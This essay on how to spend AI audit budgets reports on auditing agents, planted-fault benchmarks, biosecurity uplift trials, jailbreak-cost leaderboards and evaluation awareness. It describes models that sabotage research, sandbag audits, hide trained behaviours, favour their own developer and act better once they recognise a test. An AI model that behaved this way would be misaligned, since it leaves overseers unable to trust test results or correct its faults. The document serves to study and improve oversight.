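A developer that hides a known fault in order to release a model is the closest match to the violator in an inspection game, but the penalty for being caught may be weak. An outside evaluator such as METR can publish what it finds, but it can't fine anyone. Suppose a developer would gain 1 if the fault went undetected and lose 0.25 through delay and bad publicity if it was found. An audit would then need an 80% chance of finding the fault to deter the developer. Raising the penalty to 9 would lower the required chance to 10%, so far less testing would be needed.

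Audits before release are also about as predictable as an inspection can be, because the developer chooses the date and knows who is coming. Embedded evaluators could make their checks less predictable by choosing at random which days' records to read. The developer would need to save those records automatically, as Westinghouse did with its mailbox. The evaluators would also need to stay, because a four-month pilot like Apollo's at OpenAI deters little once it has ended.

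Deterrence makes less sense for the model itself, because many of a model's faults are accidents of training and there is no good reason to assume that it weighs the risk of detection against some gain. But a model that recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra often did, causes the same problem as Munich's fare dodgers, whatever the reason for its behaviour. More tests of the same recognisable kind would not solve this, so auditors should spend some of their budget on making tests harder to tell apart from real use.

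### Random or targeted inspection

The best evidence on how to choose targets comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. They also assigned the extra inspections at random, so the regulator could not direct them at plants it suspected. A separate experiment in Gujarat tested who pays auditors.

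Doubling the inspections made the plants only slightly more compliant. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, so they used the results to model how the regulator normally works. When the regulator could choose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

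The experiment directly measured the small effect of the extra inspections, while the threefold advantage depends on the model being right. Weak penalties probably explain part of both results. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters. If so, a random inspection of a moderately dirty plant would have had few consequences, and inspection game theory predicts that such inspections deter very little.

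The regulator's choices were also far from ideal, because it had poor information about which plants were polluting. Its targeting still beat random choice, but Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Random tax audits measure evasion better than targeted audits, which mostly examine people the authority already suspects. In Denmark, a team led by the economist Henrik Kleven studied more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayers reported. The audits led people to report more of this self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on the income that employers or banks also reported.

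The Danish result suggests that AI auditors should check claims that rest only on a developer's word before those that someone else can confirm. The Gujarat result suggests that they should spend most of their effort where they already suspect a problem. Neither result transfers perfectly to AI. The regulator in Gujarat could return to the same plants year after year and learn which ones were dirty, while an AI auditor often has a few days with a new model whose faults may be in unfamiliar places.

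Auditors should therefore keep some random checks to find out what their targeting misses. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, people could easily read all 34 transcripts with serious flags for GPT-6 Astra, but reading them would not show how many serious cases the monitoring had missed. If they also read 300 of the other transcripts at random and found nothing, there could still be up to about 540 missed cases. Reading 3,000 and finding nothing would lower that limit to about 54. At five minutes per transcript and $200 an hour, the smaller sample would cost $5,000 and the larger one $50,000.

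## The case for broad automated testing

Auditors who focus on suspected problems still need a way to find the ones they don't suspect. Supporters of broad automated testing think AI models can now do most of this search. An automated test is cheap enough to run on every release and in every risk area, and repeating it on the next model shows whether a fault has become more common. A model that generates thousands of unscripted conversations will also sometimes create a situation no researcher would have thought to write.

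Anthropic has made this case most clearly, though it also pays for red-teaming and interpretability work. When it released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025, it said the volume and complexity of models' possible behaviours "far exceeds what researchers can manually test". When it released Bloom, a companion tool, it added that hand-built evaluations take a long time to develop and can soon become obsolete, because they may end up in new models' training data or become too easy for those models. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

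### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model that tests another model, called the target. Petri works like this:

1. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" in plain English. It might ask whether a target working inside a company would report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.
2. The auditor turns this into a scenario. It invents a company, writes the target's standing instructions and gives it imaginary tools, such as email and a file search.
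3. The auditor then plays everyone and everything else. It sends the target messages as a user and makes up a result each time the target uses a tool. If the conversation is going nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something different.
4. A judge, which is also a model, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour.
5. Researchers read the worst-scoring transcripts, revise the seed and run it again.

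Petri runs many seeds at once, and trying a new idea takes only minutes of a researcher's time. Anthropic could therefore change one detail at a time in its whistleblowing tests, without having to write a new set of fake emails and documents by hand for each version. Some models tried to report their fictional employer even when its "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in sweets, which suggests they were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm.

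Bloom suits a researcher who already knows what to look for. Given a description of one behaviour, it works out how the behaviour might appear, writes scenarios that could provoke it, runs them and scores the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to measure four behaviours in 16 models, which took 19,200 rollouts but only a few days of design work.

### How often the agents succeed

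Researchers plant faults in models to measure how well an auditing agent finds them. A person can take such a test only once, because they then know the answer, but an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three agents on planted faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 versions of an open model and trained those versions not to admit it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones.

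| Auditor | Task | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, one run | Find a hidden goal | 13% | Anthropic |
| Investigator agent, many runs pooled | Find the same hidden goal | 42% | Anthropic |
| Evaluation-building agent | Build a test for a named behaviour | 88% | Anthropic |
| Red-teaming agent | Find unnamed behaviours | 7 of 10 | Anthropic |
| Bloom | Measure a named behaviour | 9 of 10 | Gupta and colleagues |
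| Investigator agent, chat only | Find a behaviour the model won't admit | about 37% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Investigator agent, best tools | Find a behaviour the model won't admit | over 50% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Petri alone | Identify saboteurs | 1 of 3 | Treutlein and colleagues |
| Petri and a human reader | Identify saboteurs | 3 of 3 | Treutlein and colleagues |

The agents are much better at measuring a fault that someone has described than at discovering one. Bloom's single miss wasn't a real failure, because the ordinary model promoted itself as often as the one instructed to. The main evidence that agents find what nobody thought to look for comes from the red-teaming agent. It found seven of the ten planted behaviours, and it also found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into blissful spiritual talk, which hardly anyone would have written a benchmark for.

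Some of these figures are probably too high. The AuditBench agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Anthropic also used the same hidden-goal test to develop its investigator and to evaluate it. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### What an automated audit costs

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost of a Petri audit, but the GPT-6.2 Astra prices given earlier allow a rough estimate. It assumes a conversation of 30 turns, in each of which the auditor writes 2,000 tokens, half of them private reasoning, and the target writes 1,000. The auditor would cost about $3.20, the target $1.90 and the judge $0.60, or $5.70 in total. At that price, the 2,100 conversations in Treutlein and colleagues' audit would cost about $12,000, and the 4,100 in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 would cost about $23,000.

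Switching to a cheaper auditor would save the most money, since the auditor usually uses the most tokens. But Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a guide to the current version of Petri, warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which describes a rival tool with token costs about 1.7 times lower, warns that an auditor that is too strong can push even safe models' scores to the bottom of the scale, hiding the differences between them. Both warnings can be right, because testers need the strongest auditor available when they are looking for faults, but one that leaves room for scores to differ when they are comparing models.

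### Shorter benchmarks

Testers can also save money by shortening benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers could use 100 to 200 times less computing on HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Testing 30 models on HELM had cost roughly $100,000, so a similar ranking would have cost $500 to $1,000. Another team shrank a 14,000-question knowledge test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because a small share of the questions often accounts for most of the difference between models.

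Agent benchmarks shrink much less, because each task is long and its result varies from run to run. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It would have reduced the $40,000 bill for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to between $11,000 and $20,000.

These savings don't carry over to tests for rare harms. Ranking models depends on questions that some models pass and others fail, but rare harms tend to appear on questions that almost every model passes, which a filter like Ndzomga's removes. Choosing a smaller set of questions at random also loses most of the evidence. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 14,000 prompts would produce about 14 harmful answers, while a random 100 of those prompts would have about a 10% chance of producing any. If neither test found any harm,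 the upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.02% for the long test and 3% for the short one. A developer can use a short benchmark to check whether a checkpoint has become generally worse, but not to show that it is safe.

### Checking the tests themselves

Running many tests is of little use if the tests are faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent read the instructions, files and marking rules for individual benchmark tasks and look for mistakes, such as a marking script that rejects correct answers. This cost about $0.60 a task, so checking all 34,285 tasks in their study, from 168 benchmarks, would cost about $21,000.

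The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 42.2% for safety benchmarks, where about half of the problems were in the marking. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. On one benchmark of computer tasks, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed without seeing its results.

The figure for safety benchmarks is less certain than the overall one. None of the findings that people reviewed came from a safety benchmark, and seven of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about three-quarters of the flagged tasks. In one of them, the agent flagged 115 of 116 tasks, which looks more like one fault in the shared design, or one misunderstanding by the agent, than 115 separate mistakes. But checking a 500-task benchmark costs only about $300, so it makes sense to check it before spending thousands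 of dollars running it.

### What people still have to read

The summary of an automated audit can leave out the audit's most important findings. In the sabotage experiment, Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts also showed the other two committing sabotage, and Petri's notes on those transcripts nearly always recorded it, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other transcripts. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more often than a normal Claude model, which made the serious cases harder to pick out.

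A researcher who read some of the worst-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. At $200 an hour, that time would cost up to $400, for an audit that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. But the saboteurs made no real attempt to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal", so confirming subtler sabotage would take longer.

False alarms give experts more to read. Even a successful AuditBench run could end with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. If an expert paid $200 an hour needs an hour to check each guess, checking all ten costs $2,000. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents followed false leads from noisy tools, and sometimes saw the planted behaviour without recognising it as the one they were looking for. Automated auditing can still be worth buying, but much of what it finds will be wasted if the budget covers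 only computing and not expert review.

### Shared blind spots

An auditor that learned from much the same text as its target may fail to imagine the situations in which the target misbehaves. Running the audit again helps only if the first failure was partly bad luck. The agent in AuditBench had an average success rate of 37%. If it had that chance of finding every fault, five independent runs would all miss a given fault only about 10% of the time. But its success rate depended on the behaviour. It easily spotted models that flattered their users, because they did so in almost every reply. It failed every time with one model trained to argue subtly against AI regulation, so more runs of the same agent would not have helped.

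Changing the method worked better with another AuditBench model, which gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent discovered this by having the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with effusive praise. This is a much cheaper way to find a rare trigger than guessing at random, though it may fail with models trained in other ways.

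Changing the auditor can matter as much. Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to become increasingly excitable during a conversation. Its score differed from an ordinary model's by about six points out of ten with other auditors, but by only about one point with GPT-5 as the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors from different developers, which costs about the same as running one auditor twice and probably misses fewer problems.

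Even two different auditors can both produce scenarios that look like tests. Petri 2.0 added a check that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and researchers also made the seeds more realistic. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Some models then overlooked the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more ordinary material. A fall in misbehaviour after such a change could therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Petri 3.0 in May. This version has an add-on that runs the target with the real instructions and software it would have in use.

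Improvised scenarios also make repeated audits harder to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that, by default, Petri invents different files, user replies and surrounding software on each run. Two releases could get different scores because they faced different situations. A developer that wants to track one fault from release to release also needs some fixed tests, which Bloom can provide for single questions.

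### Models that judge their relatives

A model may be too lenient when it judges others from the same developer. In Anthropic's first Petri results, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least risky model tested, slightly ahead of GPT-5. That may have been correct, but outsiders had good reason to want an independent check. Some models do favour their own work when choosing between it and someone else's. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did this less when it reasoned for longer, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

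Developers can check a judge against people quite cheaply. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of 11 judges on 40 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with human scores, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by correcting Claude's mistakes, which probably gave Claude an advantage. Forty transcripts are also too few to show how a judge handles rare kinds of harm.

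A panel of judges reduces the problem. In Petri 2.0, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Two extra judges would add only about 20% to the cost estimate above. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

### An auditor that holds back

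Besides having blind spots and biases, a model could do an audit badly on purpose. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues consider whether a model might undermine this work, for example by designing flawed experiments. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to look for quiet sabotage of AI safety research. Bloom flagged sabotage by an ordinary Claude model in 14% of the scenarios, usually as slightly worse work rather than open refusal. The scenarios were designed to provoke sabotage and another model scored them, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in real research.

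An auditing agent might also hold back because a well-behaved model may be reluctant to deceive the target and tempt it into doing harm, as the job requires. Bloom keeps reminding its agents what the test is for, partly to stop them refusing. Refusals are easier to notice than half-hearted audits, which can look like clean results.

An audit team could check for this by giving its agent matched tasks, some presented as safety research and others as ordinary work. If the agent completed 20% of the ordinary tasks but only 10% of the safety ones, the team would need about 200 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which is practical only with automation. The team could also hide models with planted faults among the real ones. Suppose the agent normally finds 90% of such faults but has begun to miss half of them. If the team planted ten models and raised an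 alarm at three or more misses, it would have a 95% chance of noticing the change and a 7% chance of a false alarm. At $12,000 per audit, the ten audits would cost about $120,000, plus the cost of making the models.

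## The case for concentrating on rare, severe harms

An automated audit can score a model's advice on growing a virus, but finding out whether a person who followed that advice would succeed takes a laboratory, volunteers and months of expert work. Some people think auditors should spend most of their scarce expert time on questions like this, even if that leaves less for testing everyday failures.

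Their argument rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% in a second survey. If either outcome counts as a $1 trillion loss, a 0.2% chance means an expected loss of $2 billion for that year. Cutting the chance by a hundredth, from 0.2% to 0.198%, would be worth $20 million, more than twenty times the middle cost estimate for all the tests on one release.

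That forecast includes outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI. But when Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at key laboratory tasks, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. On the same assumption, that increase is worth $4 billion a year.

Severe harms are also harder to undo. A developer can correct a common fault once complaints or monitoring reveal it, although the correction comes too late for the people already harmed. If a model has helped someone start an outbreak, correcting the model won't undo the outbreak.

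### Thresholds that trigger costlier tests

The largest developers have built this view into their safety policies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's policy tracks a dangerous ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Most everyday harms do not meet all five conditions. Google DeepMind (2025) says its policy addresses risks "in proportion to their severity".

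METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of 12 companies and found that most use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that could sabotage important work, and one for models that could automate AI research.

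Thresholds save money when a cheap test can show that a model is well below them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the steps most clearly. After each round of training on a model, Google first checks the new version's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. If the version seems materially more capable, Google may run light, partly automated versions of its "early warning evaluations". A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company, with tools and extra computing to bring out its abilities. Google also sets an alert level below each critical threshold, to flag a model that might cross the threshold before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert level gets a closer analysis, with outside experts if necessary.

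OpenAI combines "deep dives" led by experts with automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because a more skilled or patient user might get more out of the model.

Screening can rule out a dangerous capability or fail to, as two releases show. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than the more capable Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its policy. Four weeks later, OpenAI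 confirmed that Astra had reached that level. By then it had encrypted the model's checkpoints and isolated them more strictly, and it planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first.

Screening by comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model. It also stops saving money once every new model fails the screen, and this has largely happened in biology. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a researcher at METR (2026). A developer whose model fails the screen can either pay for a harder test or assume that the model is dangerous and add safeguards.

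The policies also leave developers a lot of discretion. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Early versions of its policy committed it to pausing development if the required safeguards weren't ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. So a costly test may show that a model is dangerous without automatically stopping its release.

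### What system cards cover

System cards give a rough picture of how developers divide their testing between risk areas. The table uses cards from two companies.

| Risk area | Model | What the card contains | Outside testers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms | GPT-6 Astra | At least eight groups of tests | None named in those sections |
| Loss of control | GPT-6 Astra | At least nine tests | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
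| Cyber misuse | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Tests of both abilities and safeguards | Trajectory Labs |
| Biological misuse | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ten tests over about 11 pages | CAISI, a US government testing centre |
| Chemical and nuclear misuse | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two short sections that start on the same page | None in the section titles |

Everyday harms get plenty of attention by this measure. OpenAI gave Astra a separate set of tests for users under 18, but the outside testers worked mainly on severe risks.

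Coverage also differs widely among the severe risks. The contents pages of Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 list far more on biology than on chemical or nuclear weapons. For Claude Mythos Preview, the chemical assessment included red-teaming by two experts, according to Section 2 of an online summary of that model's card.

Test counts and section lengths don't show how much developers spend on each risk area. An $8,000 short-answer benchmark, a $2 million human trial and OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks each count as one test. A section may be short because its details are too dangerous to publish, and monitoring after release can be very expensive but take up only a paragraph. Outsiders can't know whether developers put severe harms first unless developers publish their spending by risk area.

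The most expensive tests, such as human uplift trials, have been rare. These trials measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial on biological weapons. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan, so the trial tested planning and not laboratory skill.

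### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in a real laboratory began that summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

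The participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no help from staff. Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

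Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This gives no evidence that AI helped and only weak evidence that it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it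 deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

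A larger trial of the same design would still leave important questions open. The participants received their materials and worked on separate tasks, so the results don't show whether they could have set up a laboratory or finished a whole project. They may not have got the best out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The participants were also novices, and trained scientists may be a greater concern because AI could help them more. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

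The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR's post, whose author helped run it. That is about $12,400 per participant. The post compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, one estimated at $400,000 and the other $2.9 million. Its author thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a complicated operation, limits these trials more than money does.

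Some of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. The forum said in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results before publication. Two of the funders, including the forum, were represented on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers had also registered their main measure in advance, which makes it hard to hide an unwelcome result.

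The median forecaster had expected 27% of the trial's AI group to complete all three tasks, about five times the real figure. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell by 0.1 percentage points, which at $1 trillion per outbreak changes the expected loss by $1 billion. A $1.9 million test that can change an estimate this much is cheap, provided that someone would decide differently because of it.

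Such trials can't fit into the weeks before a release. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR's post therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the cheap tests used for each release are still reliable. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial costs relatively little. But this schedule works only if a developer can strengthen its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has let people download the model's weights.

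### Testing safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them

A developer that already assumes its model is dangerous will often learn more from testing the model's safeguards than from another uplift trial. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four models by estimating what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. The group ran several hundred thousand automated prompts for the comparison.

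Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for cyber misuse alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

The price of an attack is easier to use than its success rate because an auditor can compare the price with what a likely attacker could afford. Auditors can also measure an attacker's effort by counting attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages, files and other outside content could make OpenAI's models take harmful actions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

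The $14,000 figure is not very reassuring. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, which might have millions of dollars. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, and found that for some models, real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The figure covers only the search for an attack, and copying a published one is free.

This kind of test gets more expensive as safeguards improve. An auditor would have to spend about $1 million attacking a model to show that it could withstand $1 million of similar attacks. But an attacker who fails against one model can try another. FAR.AI suggests using its results to direct limited testing budgets to the models and risk areas that most need scrutiny. For a government or a shared fund, this probably means spending the next dollar on the weaker models, although a developer has little reason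 to pay for tests of its competitors.

### Frequent harms and uncertain catastrophes

Critics of this approach point out that ordinary users are already being harmed. Families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in chatbots. Each of these harms is smaller than a pandemic, but they can add up. At ChatGPT's scale, a harm that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 900,000 times a year. If each case did $2,000 of damage, the annual loss would be $1.8 billion, almost as much as the $2 billion calculated above for a major outbreak.

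The $2,000 is a guess, but an auditor could improve on it by studying real cases. Auditors have far fewer catastrophes to study. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, which implies an expected loss of between $50 million and $10 billion. Everyday harms would look far more important at the low end of that range and far less important at the high end. The same forecasters had also badly misjudged a trial whose results were only months away, so there is little reason to trust their median to within a factor of ten.

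One reply is that the calculation includes only the smallest outbreak that would qualify. A pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage would add as much to the expected loss at a tenth of the probability, and forecasters can't easily distinguish 0.2% from 0.02%. That makes severe harms hard to dismiss, but the same reasoning can justify almost any budget, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster.

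Uncertainty about rare, severe harms is itself a reason to test for them. After forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved notably closer together. Some of that convergence may have come from people moving towards the group, but the trial also gave them a measurement where they had relied mainly on opinion. Developers rarely learn as much from another everyday benchmark, since they already run many of them and can learn more about common failures from real use.

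The two kinds of testing also compete less than they seem to. Experts in virology and cyber attacks can do little to improve a test for eating disorders. That test needs some time from clinicians, but most of its cost is computing, which is cheap for short answers. Developers can therefore reserve scarce specialists for severe harms without neglecting everyday ones, as long as they still pay for broad automated tests and for people to check them.

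The critics have a stronger case about harms that are gradual but serious. A model that slightly worsened the mental health of millions of people could do enormous damage without meeting OpenAI's conditions for a tracked ability. Google's policy covers some of these harms with a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In April 2026 Google also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks that are significant but not yet severe. So far these levels cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not harm to users' mental health.

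## The case for paying for access to the inside

Broad automated tests and expert exercises both mostly measure how a model behaves during testing, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Some people therefore want auditors to spend more on access to the model's activations, full reasoning and training data, and to the developer's internal logs, even if that means running fewer tests.

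Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an early statement of this view, argued that auditors should establish both what a model does and why. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing research group AVERI, goes further, arguing that evaluators with only black-box access "must act under the assumption that evaluation awareness is always present". The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, although Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, since its main work is testing models for deception.

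The zero-failure bound shows what is at stake. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the trials. Only the other trials provide any evidence, so the upper limit on its harm rate in real use becomes:

3 / (n × (1 − r))

If r is 90%, ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 3,000 clean trials instead of 300. For long agent runs, this raises the cost from $30,000 to $300,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials is enough.

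The auditor also has to know r. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. If it recognised the test only in those samples, the auditor could afford to make up for them by running about twice as many. But models don't always say when they recognise a test, as Mythos 5.1 showed, so an auditor who sees only text can't measure r.

### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The collection had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use.

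They scored the answers with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

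Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which real conversations the researchers use, since every model tested was more likely to judge a conversation to be real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies.

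Reading a model's internals can show how often it recognises tests without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. In a breakdown by turn, the model mentioned the possibility in only 1.1% of turns, and in another 6.5% only its activations suggested awareness. Someone reading only the text would have missed about 85% of these clear cases. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

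The most recent figures are higher, but they aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview because they count only transcripts in which the readouts linked recognition to a concrete choice by the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports test recognition in 43% of audit transcripts, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The rates were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

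As cheema points out, the card gives little idea of how those choices changed. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might behave worse because a test has no real consequences. A recognition rate therefore gives reason to doubt a test result, but doesn't show whether the result overstates or understates how well the model normally behaves.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

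Apollo and OpenAI tested the effect directly by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment because it requires rewriting a model's reasoning partway through.

An outsider can run a simpler test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of rollouts in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But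 if the effect is real, a tester who made it equally obvious that the task was a test would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of nearly five.

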